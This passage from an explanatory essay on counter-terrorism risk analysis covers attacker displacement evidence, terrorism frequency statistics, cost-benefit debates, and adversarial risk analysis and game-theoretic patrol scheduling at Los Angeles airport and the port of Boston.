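The product formula can also give the right toll for the attacker who rehearses B, although few people would guess the inputs. The probability of an attack by plan B is 0.6, and its vulnerability is 1 because the attacker uses B only when it will work. For plan A, the figures are 0.4 and 0.3. Multiplying each pair by 1 million deaths and adding the results gives 720,000. An expert who left the vulnerability of B at 0.6 would get 480,000. The formula is the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities, so it gives the right answer when the inputs are right. But to find those inputs, an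 expert has to work through the attacker's decision, which the formula seemed to make unnecessary.

### When past data point the wrong way

A defender with plenty of data can still be misled. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the attackers belong to two groups, elite and ordinary. The attackers know this, but the defender does not.

| Who attacks | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
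|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that A is about four times as likely to succeed. Yet B works better for both groups. A looks more dangerous because the elite attackers nearly always use it. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

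Suppose the defender blocks A completely and everyone switches to B. Based on the bottom row, the defender would expect successes in 2,111 attacks to fall from 615 to about 230. If each group instead keeps its own success rate with B, successes rise to about 1,029.

For each type of attacker, the success rate would roughly double among the attacks that switch to B. But most ordinary attackers were already using B, so their overall rate would rise only from 9.5% to 10%, rather than roughly doubling as Brown and Cox write. Nearly all of the extra successes come from elite attackers, whose 91% success rate with B is based on just 11 attacks.

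It is also odd that elite attackers would choose A a thousand times if B works so much better. Maybe B is expensive, or maybe they tried it only on the 11 occasions when a target was unusually exposed. In that second case, they would not succeed 91% of the time in the next thousand attacks. The prediction of 1,029 successes would then fail for much the same reason as the defender's prediction of 230, because both assume that a method's success rate will stay the same when attackers use it on different occasions. The example still works as a warning about the pooled data, but it is less convincing as a forecast of what would happen after the defender blocked A.

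### Two errors in opposite directions

Defences that backfire this badly are an extreme case. The National Research Council describes two less extreme errors that analysts make if they hold attack probabilities fixed. Analysts overstate the value of a defence when attackers can switch to another target or method, and they understate it when the defence deters attackers.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a group will attack an airport terminal. An attack would succeed half the time, and a successful one would cost $200 million, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. New barriers would cut the chance of success to 25%.

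| What the group does after the barriers go up | Expected loss per year | Benefit of the barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same plans | $5 million | $5 million |
| Is largely deterred (chance of attack falls to 2%) | $1 million | $9 million |
| Switches to a railway station (50% chance of success, $160 million loss) | $8 million | $2 million |

An analyst who holds the 10% fixed will estimate the benefit at $5 million whatever the group does. If the barriers cost $4 million a year, the government will buy them even when they mostly divert attacks to the station. If they cost $7 million, it will reject them even when they would have prevented most attacks.

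Switching to the station makes sense for a group that wants to cause as much damage as possible. Before the barriers, an attempt on the terminal would do $100 million of damage on average, and an attempt on the station $80 million. The barriers reduce the terminal figure to $50 million. A group that was already choosing the most damaging target can't do more damage by switching, so switching can cancel the benefit of a defence but can't make the defence harmful. This is no longer guaranteed if the group had overlooked a more damaging target, or if it wants something other than the damage the government is counting.

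Analysts can allow for deterrence explicitly. *Benefit Cost Analysis for Counter Terrorism*, from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes a framework that counts a fall in the probability of attack as one benefit of a defence, separate from lower vulnerability and smaller losses. An analyst who uses it still needs field evidence on how many attackers will give up and how many will go elsewhere.

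### Who won the argument?

Ezell and Andrew Collins answered the criticism in a letter to the journal *Risk Analysis*. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have.

Ezell and Collins have a fair point about the example with two plans. The analyst doesn't need to know what the rehearsal will reveal, only that the attacker may be able to hold one. Their point is harder to apply to the example with elite and ordinary attackers, because an analyst who has never thought of dividing attackers into these groups won't know to correct for the difference.

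Another complaint in the letter was that toy examples do not prove that "the methods would scale" to real terrorism. Brown and Cox answered that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, and this disproves the claim that estimating a terrorist's behaviour is fundamentally no different from estimating a levee's. But it does not show that the alternative methods work, which was what the letter questioned. Brown and Cox say that better risk analysis "is easy", although the National Research Council had not found the game-theory models ready for use.

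The two sides also disagreed about how well experts forecast. Brown and Cox cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political forecasting as evidence that experts' probabilities for such events are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins pointed to a Pentagon project for predicting international crises, which had standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox then quoted an evaluation which found that naive models could come close to those standards largely by assuming that current conditions would continue. Such models miss every new outbreak of conflict. The evaluation weakens Ezell and Collins's example, but neither side produced a test of intelligence analysts' probabilities for terrorist attacks.

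The counterexamples also do not show how often real attackers behave like the invented ones. Brown and Cox's example includes an attacker against whom the conventional estimate leads to the best defence. The National Research Council reports that some experts think probabilistic methods can be appropriate when the scenario is narrow enough, as in the study of missile attacks on airliners. Broad estimates are harder to defend, because intelligence reports rarely identify the attacker, target, method and timing together. FEMA reduced its dependence on such estimates by cutting the weight of threat in some grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10.

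A defender can use probabilities even against the attacker who rehearses. Suppose the defender thinks there is a probability *q* that the attacker can find out whether B will work, and that otherwise the attacker can find out nothing. The expected toll is 60,000 + 120,000*q* with heavy defence of B and 120,000 + 24,000*q* with a split defence. These are equal when *q* is 0.625, so the defender should concentrate on B if *q* is lower and split the money if it is higher.

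Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation to avoid relying on a figure for *q*. This means choosing the action with the best worst-case result, which here is the split defence. If the attacker cannot test B, this caution leads to 60,000 more expected deaths. Estimating *q* still requires a judgement about the attacker, but whether a group can rehearse an attack is a narrower question than which attack it will choose, and intelligence agencies have a better chance of answering it.

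## How much do attackers change course when defences change?

Brown and Cox used hypothetical attackers, so their examples don't show how often real adversaries make a forecast wrong. Field studies can help, because researchers have examined what attackers did after airports, embassies, card companies and police forces changed their defences. They looked mainly for displacement, the shift of attacks to other targets, methods or times after one target becomes harder to attack.

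### Metal detectors and embassy walls

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) reports that the authorities caught 15% of the 1968 hijackers within a year, and 60% of the 1972 hijackers. They caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976. There were 11 hijackings in those four years. Landes projected the earlier trends forward and estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without screening and the higher risk of arrest. But Landes counted only hijackings, so the study can't show what would-be hijackers did instead.

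Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, modelled how quarterly counts of several kinds of transnational terrorist attack rose and fell with one another from 1968 to 1988, and tested whether any of them jumped when a new policy began. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, report the main results of that study. Metal detectors cut hijackings by just over 12 a quarter, but other hostage-taking rose by about four incidents a quarter at first and by just over five in the longer run. On those numbers, terrorists replaced between a third and a half of the lost hijackings with other hostage-taking.

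A later update of the analysis found that attacks with casualties rose by 8.83 a quarter in the short run and 12.38 in the long run. Few hijackings before 2001 killed anyone, and Gaibulloev and Sandler think terrorists moved to bloodier attacks to get news coverage. If they are right, a defence that worked at the airport may have led to deaths elsewhere.

This evidence compares the years before 1973 with the years after, so other changes could explain some of the difference. In September 1972 terrorists took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics and killed them, and imitators may account for some of the later hostage-taking. Hijackers did imitate each other. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) describes work by Holden on American hijackings from 1968 to 1972. Each successful hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts on average,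 with a median delay of 44 days, while failed hijackings led to none.

Dugan and colleagues' own results also cast some doubt on displacement. They collected 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003, and used the 828 from before 1986 to estimate how each policy changed the wait until the next attempt. Attempts became rarer after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at checkpoints. But they found no significant effect on hijackers with terrorist aims, though this doesn't prove there was none. Someone who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba had no reason to switch to assassination when airports installed detectors, so the people who stopped hijacking may have been partly different from those behind the extra attacks.

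Enders and Sandler found that fortifying American embassies reduced barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, but that assassinations rose in the long run. Gaibulloev and Sandler say the victims were diplomatic staff killed outside the protected compounds. They add that barriers lose their effect as terrorists find ways round them, such as massive truck bombs at embassies and plastic guns at airports.

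Terrorists can also change when they attack. After American aircraft bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests rose sharply, then fell steeply within a few quarters, so the average number of attacks did not change. Terrorists seem to have brought forward attacks they were already planning.

Gaibulloev and Sandler's evidence for movement between regions is weaker. They say that tighter borders after 2001 shifted attacks from North America and Europe to the Middle East, Africa and Asia. But they have no data on each country's defences over time, so they infer the cause of the shift from its timing. They also count 52 religious extremist groups that appeared between 2001 and 2006, 23 of which emerged in Iraq after the invasion. New groups fighting in Iraq would produce much the same pattern even if border security had diverted no attackers.

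### Seven studies out of 20,000

In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched for every good evaluation of a counter-terrorism policy. They found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven were at least moderately rigorous, excluding three medical studies. Those seven contained 86 separate results.

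| Defence | Outcome | Average change in incidents per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Airport screening | Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| Airport screening | All results together | −0.96 | −2.9 to +1.0 |
| Protecting embassies and diplomats | All results together | −0.45 | −2.2 to +1.3 |

The figures aren't good enough to conclude from the third row that terrorists replaced every hijacking with something else. Each is an average of published results, so it counts a type of attack as many times as researchers measured it. A bombing that wounds someone can count both as a bombing and as an incident with casualties. Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of the seven studies, most use the same chronologies of attacks, and the periods range from months to years. Lum and colleagues offer the averages only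 as illustrations.

They also conclude that fortifying embassies does not appear to reduce attacks. But if attackers switched from storming embassies to shooting diplomats in the street, the average effect would also be near zero.

The evidence on punishment is just as thin. Researchers disagree about what Landes found. Gaibulloev and Sandler report that longer sentences deterred hijackers, while Lum and colleagues, who used the version of the model that also accounts for foreign hijackings, saw no discernible effect. A newer study by Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, covering 28 European Union states over 16 years, concludes that *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism*.

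Research on displacement by terrorists has moved slowly since 2006. *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* (Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala, 2018) reviewed ten years of work on making attacks harder to carry out and listed displacement among the questions that still needed more attention. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* (Marchment, Clemmow and Gill), published in April 2025, was still a plan to map the existing evidence on protecting crowded places.

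### Chip cards

Card fraud is much more common than terrorism, and central banks publish figures on it. Chip cards are hard to copy, which makes counterfeit cards less useful in shops, but the chip gives no protection when a customer types a card number into a website. According to American Banker's *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?*, American retailers' associations predicted a "balloon squeezing" effect, in which fraud would simply move online.

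This seems to have happened abroad. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that in many countries that adopted chip cards in the 2000s, the fraud rate on remote purchases rose significantly right afterwards.

When the United States adopted chip cards in the mid-2010s, little fraud shifted to remote purchases. American debit payments run over two kinds of network, called single-message and dual-message. On single-message networks, fraud on remote purchases had already risen from 2.1 to 8.5 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, before the change. It rose by less than 3 cents over the next two years and then fell. On dual-message networks, it rose by less than 2 cents in the first two years after the change and by slightly more than 2 cents in the next two. The Kansas City Fed says this was also slower than before the change.

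The likely reason is that the old method still worked, so fraudsters had little reason to leave the shops. Hayashi (2025) found in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* that the counterfeit fraud rate on dual-message networks had not fallen after chips arrived, and that in-person fraud as a whole had risen. Displacement was not strong in the United States, but it did occur in many of the countries that switched earlier, so an analyst would have been wrong to assume the same response everywhere.

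### Crime that doesn't move

Criminologists have tested for displacement far more often than terrorism researchers have, and they usually find less than people expect. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks and lighting. They found 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement, with 574 separate checks in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places, or of kinds, that the measure did not cover. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that when crime did move, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

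These percentages are rough. According to an appendix by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, which doesn't show how much crime moved.

The evidence on policing is stronger because some of it comes from randomised trials. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies in which police concentrated on the few street corners and blocks with the most crime. Of 78 tests, 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime. The average effect was small but statistically significant, both overall and in the 27 randomised studies, where it was smaller. When researchers also measured crime in the surrounding streets, it was more likely to fall than to rise, although Braga and colleagues mention a study by Blattman and others that found modest displacement.

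*Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), from the European Union's crime prevention network (EUCPN), explains that much crime depends on a convenient local opportunity, such as an industrial estate that empties after closing time. When fences and lighting remove the opportunity, many offenders give up instead of looking for another.

There are two reasons not to apply the policing results directly to terrorists. The studies looked for displacement nearby, so they would miss a burglar who drove across town or took up card fraud. And a group that has spent months preparing an attack is probably less willing to drop it than someone who happened to notice an unlocked warehouse. But the results are still evidence against assuming that a defence only ever moves the problem elsewhere, which would make nearly all protection look worthless.

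### How regular is terrorism?

Terrorist attacks may be predictable in aggregate even if individual terrorists are not. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The number of deaths per attack has a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that most attacks kill a few people but enormous ones are much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. In a power law, the best-known heavy-tailed distribution, each tenfold increase in deaths divides the number of attacks by the same factor. If that factor were 25, then of every 1,000 attacks that killed at least 10 people, about 40 would have killed at least 100, and one or two at least 1,000.

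An analyst can therefore estimate the chance of a huge attack from the frequency of smaller ones, the option JASON had raised. Clauset and Woodard fitted a power law and some alternatives, and put the chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 during those 40 years at 11% to 35%. There were so many deadly attacks that, if they are independent, this corresponds to a chance of between 1 in 114,000 and 1 in 31,000 for each one. For the following decade, they considered three scenarios for the future of terrorism and found a probability not significantly different from the historical level.

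Susan Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduced the published debate, says that other statisticians disputed how best to model extreme events and whether terrorist attacks are independent and identically distributed. The hijackers who copied one another within weeks were clearly not acting independently. If large attacks cluster, the chance of at least one is lower, and the chance of several is higher, than if the same average number occurred independently.

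In their 2014 rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard call it puzzling that the worldwide pattern is so smooth when single attacks depend so much on circumstance. Researchers have not explained the pattern, so they can't say what would disrupt it.

### Is the spending worth it?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argue that governments should judge counter-terrorism by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *Slate*, they say there is plenty of data on how often terrorists attack and how much damage the attacks do. Their method, set out in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, needs only four quantities: the likelihood of a successful attack, the loss it would cause, the share of the risk that a measure removes, and the measure's cost. The benefit is the product of the first three.

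An analyst who doesn't trust the estimated likelihood of an attack can instead calculate how likely it would have to be to justify a defensive measure. Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of a successful attack that would cost $1 billion. The measure pays for itself only if that chance would otherwise be at least 20% a year. Officials then have to decide only whether the true chance is above or below 20%.

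Mueller and Stewart (*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, 2011) put the increase in American domestic security spending in the decade after 9/11 at more than $1 trillion. They accuse officials of focusing on worst cases and of assessing relative instead of absolute risk, as DHS had done with biological agents. According to the publisher's summary of their book *Terror, Security, and Money*, the extra spending would have been cost-effective only if it had foiled up to 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day.

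A few enormous attacks can do more damage than hundreds of small ones, so using Times Square as the comparison may understate what the spending prevents. Clauset and Woodard's estimate of an 11% to 35% chance over 40 years works out to roughly 0.3% to 1.1% a year. If another 9/11 would cost $1 trillion, an invented and deliberately high figure, the expected loss is $3 billion to $11 billion a year worldwide. The United States alone had raised its spending by an average of more than $100 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart's conclusion therefore still holds, unless the spending also prevents something much worse, such as a nuclear attack, for which there are no past cases to count.

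Another objection is that attacks may be rare because of the spending. Most of the 40-year record predates the spending, which weakens this objection. But 9/11 was a spectacular success for its planners, and earlier successful hijackings had inspired imitators, so without new security the following years might not have resembled the earlier record.

Displacement is a bigger problem for the third quantity, the share of the risk that a measure removes. An analyst who estimated that share from the fall in hijackings alone would credit metal detectors with 12 fewer attacks a quarter and miss the increase in other attacks. The error shrinks if the analyst evaluates the whole security budget, because the calculation then includes most of the alternatives attackers might turn to.

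### Totals and choices

The evidence therefore supports forecasting how many attacks a large population of attackers will make, within wide margins, much better than forecasting what they will attack. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of carrying out an attack this year, independently of the others. The total will probably be between 80 and 120. If 70 attacks would normally hit airports and the airports then install barriers, the number at airports might fall to 10 while the total hardly changes. An insurer covering every possible target could still set a sensible price, but a government deciding which target to protect next would be using out-of-date figures.

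Attempts to predict which targets attackers will choose have had little success. In *Empirical Evidence for Terrorist Targeting Frameworks*, Slocombe and Monaghan (2025) examined a checklist of features that supposedly attract terrorists. They found that several, including how exposed or iconic a target is, may be of little help in determining its attractiveness. They also warn that an attacker's motives are hard to deduce after the event, and question how far anyone can predict targets.

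The total is this steady only when there are many attackers and they don't all change their minds together. A publicised success can make many of them change their minds at once, as it did with hijackings. The total is also less steady for attacks that very few groups could attempt, including most serious biological ones.

### What makes attackers adapt quickly

Attackers adapt fastest when other methods take little money or effort, feedback is quick and they can make many attempts. Card thieves usually have all three advantages. A website accepts or rejects a stolen number within seconds, and the thief loses very little if it is rejected. Someone trying to get round an AI model's safeguards is often in a similar position. But easy alternatives matter only if the defence blocks the old method, which is why American chip cards moved so little fraud online.

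Hijackers in the early 1970s made far fewer attempts, but they learned from news reports what had worked, and half of the copies of a successful ransom hijacking came within about six weeks. Terrorist groups seem to have taken longer to switch methods. In the metal-detector studies, other attacks rose more in the long run than in the short run. So defenders may overestimate a barrier's benefit if they measure it in the first few months.

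A group preparing a biological attack has none of these advantages. Each attempt is slow and expensive, and the group may learn little about whether its plan works until it tries. It may therefore adapt slowly, but it leaves no record of past switches to measure. An analyst has to use the group's aims and abilities to work out how it would respond to a new vaccine.

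## Can an attacker's choice be calculated instead of guessed?

Even without a record of past attacks, an analyst can ask what an attacker wants and which attack would best achieve it. The National Research Council recommended this approach when it told DHS to make terrorists' choices an output of its bioterrorism model. Game theorists usually assume that the defender knows the attacker's aims, and calculate the attacker's best reply to each defence. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is meant for defenders who don't know those aims. The analyst describes the attacker's aims and beliefs with probabilities, then calculates how often each attack would be the attacker's best choice.

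### Working out the reply

In the simplest version of both methods, the defender chooses a defence *d*, the attacker sees it and chooses an attack *a*, and chance decides whether the attack succeeds. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Let D(d, a) be the defender's expected utility from a pair of choices (utility is a number for how much someone likes an outcome), and let A(d, a) be the attacker's. The attacker's best reply is

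a*(d) = the *a* that maximises A(d, a)

and the defender, who can foresee this reply, chooses

d* = the *d* that maximises D(d, a*(d)).

To do this the defender has to know A. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, set out a framework for defenders who don't. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, give the steps. The analyst draws a large number of possible attackers, *K*, each with their own aims and beliefs, and finds each one's best reply to each defence. Then

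p(a | d) ≈ (number of drawn attackers whose best reply to *d* is *a*) / *K*

d* = the *d* that maximises the sum over all attacks of p(a | d) × D(d, a).

The attack probability now depends on the defence. The other inputs are the ones an ordinary risk analysis needs.

Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, work through a small case. The attacker believes that an attack has a 50% to 100% chance of success against an undefended target and a 10% to 40% chance against a defended one. The defender doesn't know the minimum chance of success the attacker would require before attacking, but puts it at a third on average. From these judgements, without anyone having to estimate the probability of an attack directly, they calculate that it is 92% without the defence and 43% with it.

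ARA is closer to game theory than its supporters sometimes suggest. Game theorists have long handled uncertainty about an opponent by dividing opponents into types and giving each type a probability. Banks and colleagues show that in this two-move game the two methods lead to the same defence. ARA adds a procedure for deciding what the types are and how likely each is.

### Two sites and one guard

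Suppose a defender has one guard and two sites. A successful attack would cost $100 million at site 1 and $60 million at site 2. An attack succeeds 80% of the time at an unguarded site and 20% at a guarded one. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each site, but thinks site 1's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and site 2's anything from 0 to 5.

With no guard, the attacker chooses whichever site they value more. Half the time, they value site 1 above 5 and always choose it. The other half of the time, they value both sites between 0 and 5 and are equally likely to choose either. So the attacker chooses site 1 with probability 75%, and the expected loss is 0.75 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 60, or $72 million.

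If the guard stands at site 1, an attacker who values the sites at 6 and 2 compares 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 with 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and goes to site 2. An attacker who values them at 9 and 1 still prefers site 1. Out of 1,000 attackers drawn at random, about 250 would attack site 1 despite the guard.

| Defence | Chance that the attacker chooses site 1 | Expected loss ($ million) | Expected loss if that chance stayed at 75% ($ million) |
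|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 75% | 72 | 72 |
| Guard at site 1 | 25% | 41 | 27 |
| Guard at site 2 | 93.75% | 75.75 | 63 |

An analyst who held the attack probabilities fixed would still put the guard at site 1, but would overstate the benefit by nearly half. The error is worse in the bottom row, where the analyst would expect a guard at site 2 to save $9 million, but it adds $3.75 million to the loss. Without a guard, a quarter of attackers prefer site 2. The guard drives three-quarters of those attackers to site 1, where an attack does more damage.

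A simpler calculation would have led to the same decision, though with the wrong loss figures. If the defender assumes a single attacker with the average values, 5 and 2.5, that attacker always avoids the guard. The expected loss is then $48 million with a guard at site 1 and $80 million otherwise, so the defender still guards site 1.

### How hard will the attacker try?

Attackers also decide how much effort to put into an attack. Vicki Bier, who had reservations about relying only on event trees, studied this with Jun Zhuang after the 9/11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, when the American government was dividing money between terrorism and natural disasters. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, illustrate their model with a target that an attack damages with probability

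a / (10 × (a + d + c))

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is spending on defence and *c* is the security the target already has. The attacker multiplies this probability by the value of the damage and subtracts the cost of the effort.

Take *c* = 1. If the attacker values the damage at 10 or less, the target isn't worth attacking at all. Between 10 and 40, any extra defence makes the attacker try less hard. Above 40, the first increases in defence make the attacker try harder, and only later ones discourage the attack. At a value of 500, the formula gives these results:

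| Spending on defence | Attacker's effort | Chance of damage | Chance of damage if effort stayed at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 8.4 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

The defence always helps, even when the attacker doubles their effort. But an analyst who ignored the attacker's reaction would overrate the moderate defences and underrate the strongest one.

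When an attacker is determined, flood protection becomes more worthwhile relative to protection against terrorism, because an attacker can respond by trying harder and a flood can't. Having more targets has the same effect, because terrorists can attack the ones the government doesn't protect. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a defender with a single target spends 1 unit protecting it from terrorism and nothing protecting it from natural disasters. When they add a second target that the terrorists value 30 times as much, the defender spends 0.5 protecting the second target from terrorism and 0.4 protecting the first from natural disasters.

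They suggest that DHS's emphasis on terrorism over natural disasters may have been misplaced, though they exempt intelligence and border security, which protect every target at once. They don't expect anyone to set a budget with the model, because its inputs are hard to estimate. The model gives a reason to doubt that fortifying hundreds of places is worth the money, but DHS can't use it to calculate how many to fortify.

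### Moves after the attack

A government can also act after an attack, for example by handing out medicine, and a careful attacker will allow for this. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua cite defender-attacker-defender models by Gerald Brown and colleagues and by Gregory Parnell and colleagues, whose work dealt with bioterrorism. Brown, Parnell and David Banks, a founder of ARA, helped write the National Research Council's review of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, so some of the people who recommended such models were also building them.

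Analysts solve these models backwards. They find the defender's best response to each attack, then the attack that does best against those responses, and finally the preparation that leaves the attacker with the least attractive options.

In the earlier vaccine example, terrorists got around the vaccine against agent A by using agent B, which kills 6,000 people. Suppose that, for the same price, the government could instead train medical teams to go wherever an attack happens and halve the deaths from either agent. Terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible would respond to the teams by using A, which would then kill 5,000 instead of 10,000. Against these terrorists, the government should train the teams, because 5,000 deaths are fewer than the 6,000 B would cause if it chose the vaccine. If the chance of A were fixed at 70%, the vaccine would look much better, with an expected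 toll of 2,500 compared with 4,400 for the teams.

The terrorists in this example know how well the teams will perform. Real terrorists would have to guess, and in ARA the analyst has to put probabilities on their guesses. Rios and Rios Insua cite a study that used this approach to advise a shipowner on defending against pirates off Somalia.

### Patrols in Los Angeles and Boston

Several American security agencies have used attacker-defender games to schedule patrols. In the two-site example, a guard who is always at site 1 leaves site 2 permanently exposed. The guard could instead spend 80% of days, chosen at random, at site 1 and the rest at site 2. If the attacker can learn these odds but not where the guard will be on a given day, the expected loss falls from $41 million to about $36.7 million.

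Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to place road checkpoints in August 2007 and to send dog teams to terminals that November. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes how it works. The police give the program several types of attacker, each with a probability and a list of gains and losses for every combination of attack and patrol. ARMOR calculates the odds for each patrol that give the police the best expected result, assuming the attackers have watched long enough to learn those odds. It then uses the odds to draw a random schedule. Officers can overrule the schedule, and the program warns them if their changes make it much worse.

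Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a schedule that gave every option equal odds. On one Friday, three dog teams scored 1.37 with ARMOR, while six teams scored −1.47 with equal odds. This comparison favours ARMOR because the scores come from the same gains and losses that ARMOR maximises. With the same number of teams, equal odds could at best tie. The airport police had previously alternated checkpoints rather than using equal odds, so one open today would be closed tomorrow. An attacker could have spotted that pattern within a week.

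The police liked ARMOR, partly because it saved them from drawing up schedules. Officers at the checkpoints it scheduled made several arrests, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, so officers might have caught the same people under the old schedules.

The US Coast Guard has used a similar program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston since April 2011. Defense Media Network reports that planners chose Boston for the trial partly because its geography is relatively simple. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) explains that the earlier programs assumed a perfectly rational attacker. PROTECT assumes that attackers usually prefer better targets but sometimes choose worse ones, a pattern game theorists call quantal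 response. In simulations, its schedules held up better than those built for a perfectly rational attacker when the researchers added real-world uncertainties.

The Coast Guard's evaluation was broader than the one in Los Angeles. It compared PROTECT's schedules with schedules made by people, and a team of mock attackers studied the patrols from before and after the change. The Coast Guard judged the Boston trial a success and began testing the program in New York. Mock attackers are a better test than the model's own scores because they can notice things the programmers left out. But they are still on the defender's side, and neither evaluation could show whether the patrols had deterred a real attack.

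### How much must each side know about the other?

Standard game theory assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other side knows its own, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide what they want and what they know. Banks and colleagues list it among eight complaints about game theory, although they admit that none of the eight is decisive.

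Zhuang and Bier assume common knowledge, but reply that relaxing this assumption may not matter much. In earlier work, Bier and others studied a defender who didn't know how the attacker valued the targets. The defender hedged a little, but the solution didn't change radically. The two-site example supports them on the defender's decision, since using the average attacker was enough to decide where to place the guard.

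Dropping the assumption of common knowledge creates a different difficulty when neither side can see the other's move. The defender's best choice depends on what the attacker will do, which depends on what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on with no natural end. Supporters of ARA stop when they run out of information and treat every remaining possibility as equally likely.

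Rios and Rios Insua apply this approach to an invented case in which a government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights. Hijackers can't tell whether marshals are on board, so the analyst models how the more sophisticated hijackers would predict the government's decision. That requires knowing what they think the government expects of them. The analyst stops modeling at this point and lets the probability be anything from 0 to 1. The resulting chance of an attempted hijacking is 75%, and the government's expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

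With the government's utilities in the example, marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempt is above about 31%, so the analyst could have stopped much earlier. Rios and Rios Insua recommend checking whether the advice changes when the analyst changes the final assumption. If it does, the defender needs more intelligence before acting.

Banks and colleagues add that, outside highly structured games such as chess, people in experiments rarely reason more than two levels deep. The problem is also smaller when the attacker can see the defence and so doesn't need to predict it.

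### When the analyst is wrong about the attacker

Guessing attackers' motives instead of their attacks helps only if the guesses about motives are reasonably good. Suppose the defender in the two-site example assumes that site 2's value to attackers is between 0 and 5, when it can be anything from 0 to 50. The expected loss is then about $47 million with the guard at site 1 and $39 million with the guard at site 2, so the guard should be at site 2 rather than at site 1, where the original calculation placed it. Still, the best site changes only if the true upper limit is at least nearly eight times the defender's estimate, so the original advice can survive quite a large mistake.

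The analyst may also be wrong about how the attacker chooses. Banks and colleagues call this concept uncertainty, and suggest spreading the probability over several kinds of attacker. For example, an analyst might give a one-third chance each to an attacker who follows game theory, one who doesn't think strategically, and one who assumes the defender doesn't think strategically. Rios and Rios Insua argue that research on terrorists supports treating them as fairly rational. Neither approach helps with an attack the analyst has never thought of, since none of the simulated attackers can choose it.

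Ríos Insua and colleagues say that breaking the question into parts, as ARA does, tends to give more precise probabilities than asking experts directly. For comparison, they assumed that experts asked directly might give any probabilities at all, as long as an attack was no more likely with the defence than without it. The variance of these assumed answers was about 0.056, compared with about 0.000022 for the ARA estimates.

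But these two numbers measure different things. Each ARA estimate came from 10,000 simulated attackers, and under the assumptions of the test two-thirds of them attack an undefended target. Random sampling alone would give a variance of (2/3 × 1/3) / 10,000, or 0.000022. So the comparison measures how much the answer varies when the computer repeats the simulation with the same assumptions. A longer run would reduce the variance further even if every assumption about the attacker were wrong. There may still be good reason to ask about motives and odds separately, but it comes from experience with other forecasting problems. Ríos Insua and colleagues say that behavioural experiments to test this approach for adversaries are still to come.

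### Too many moves

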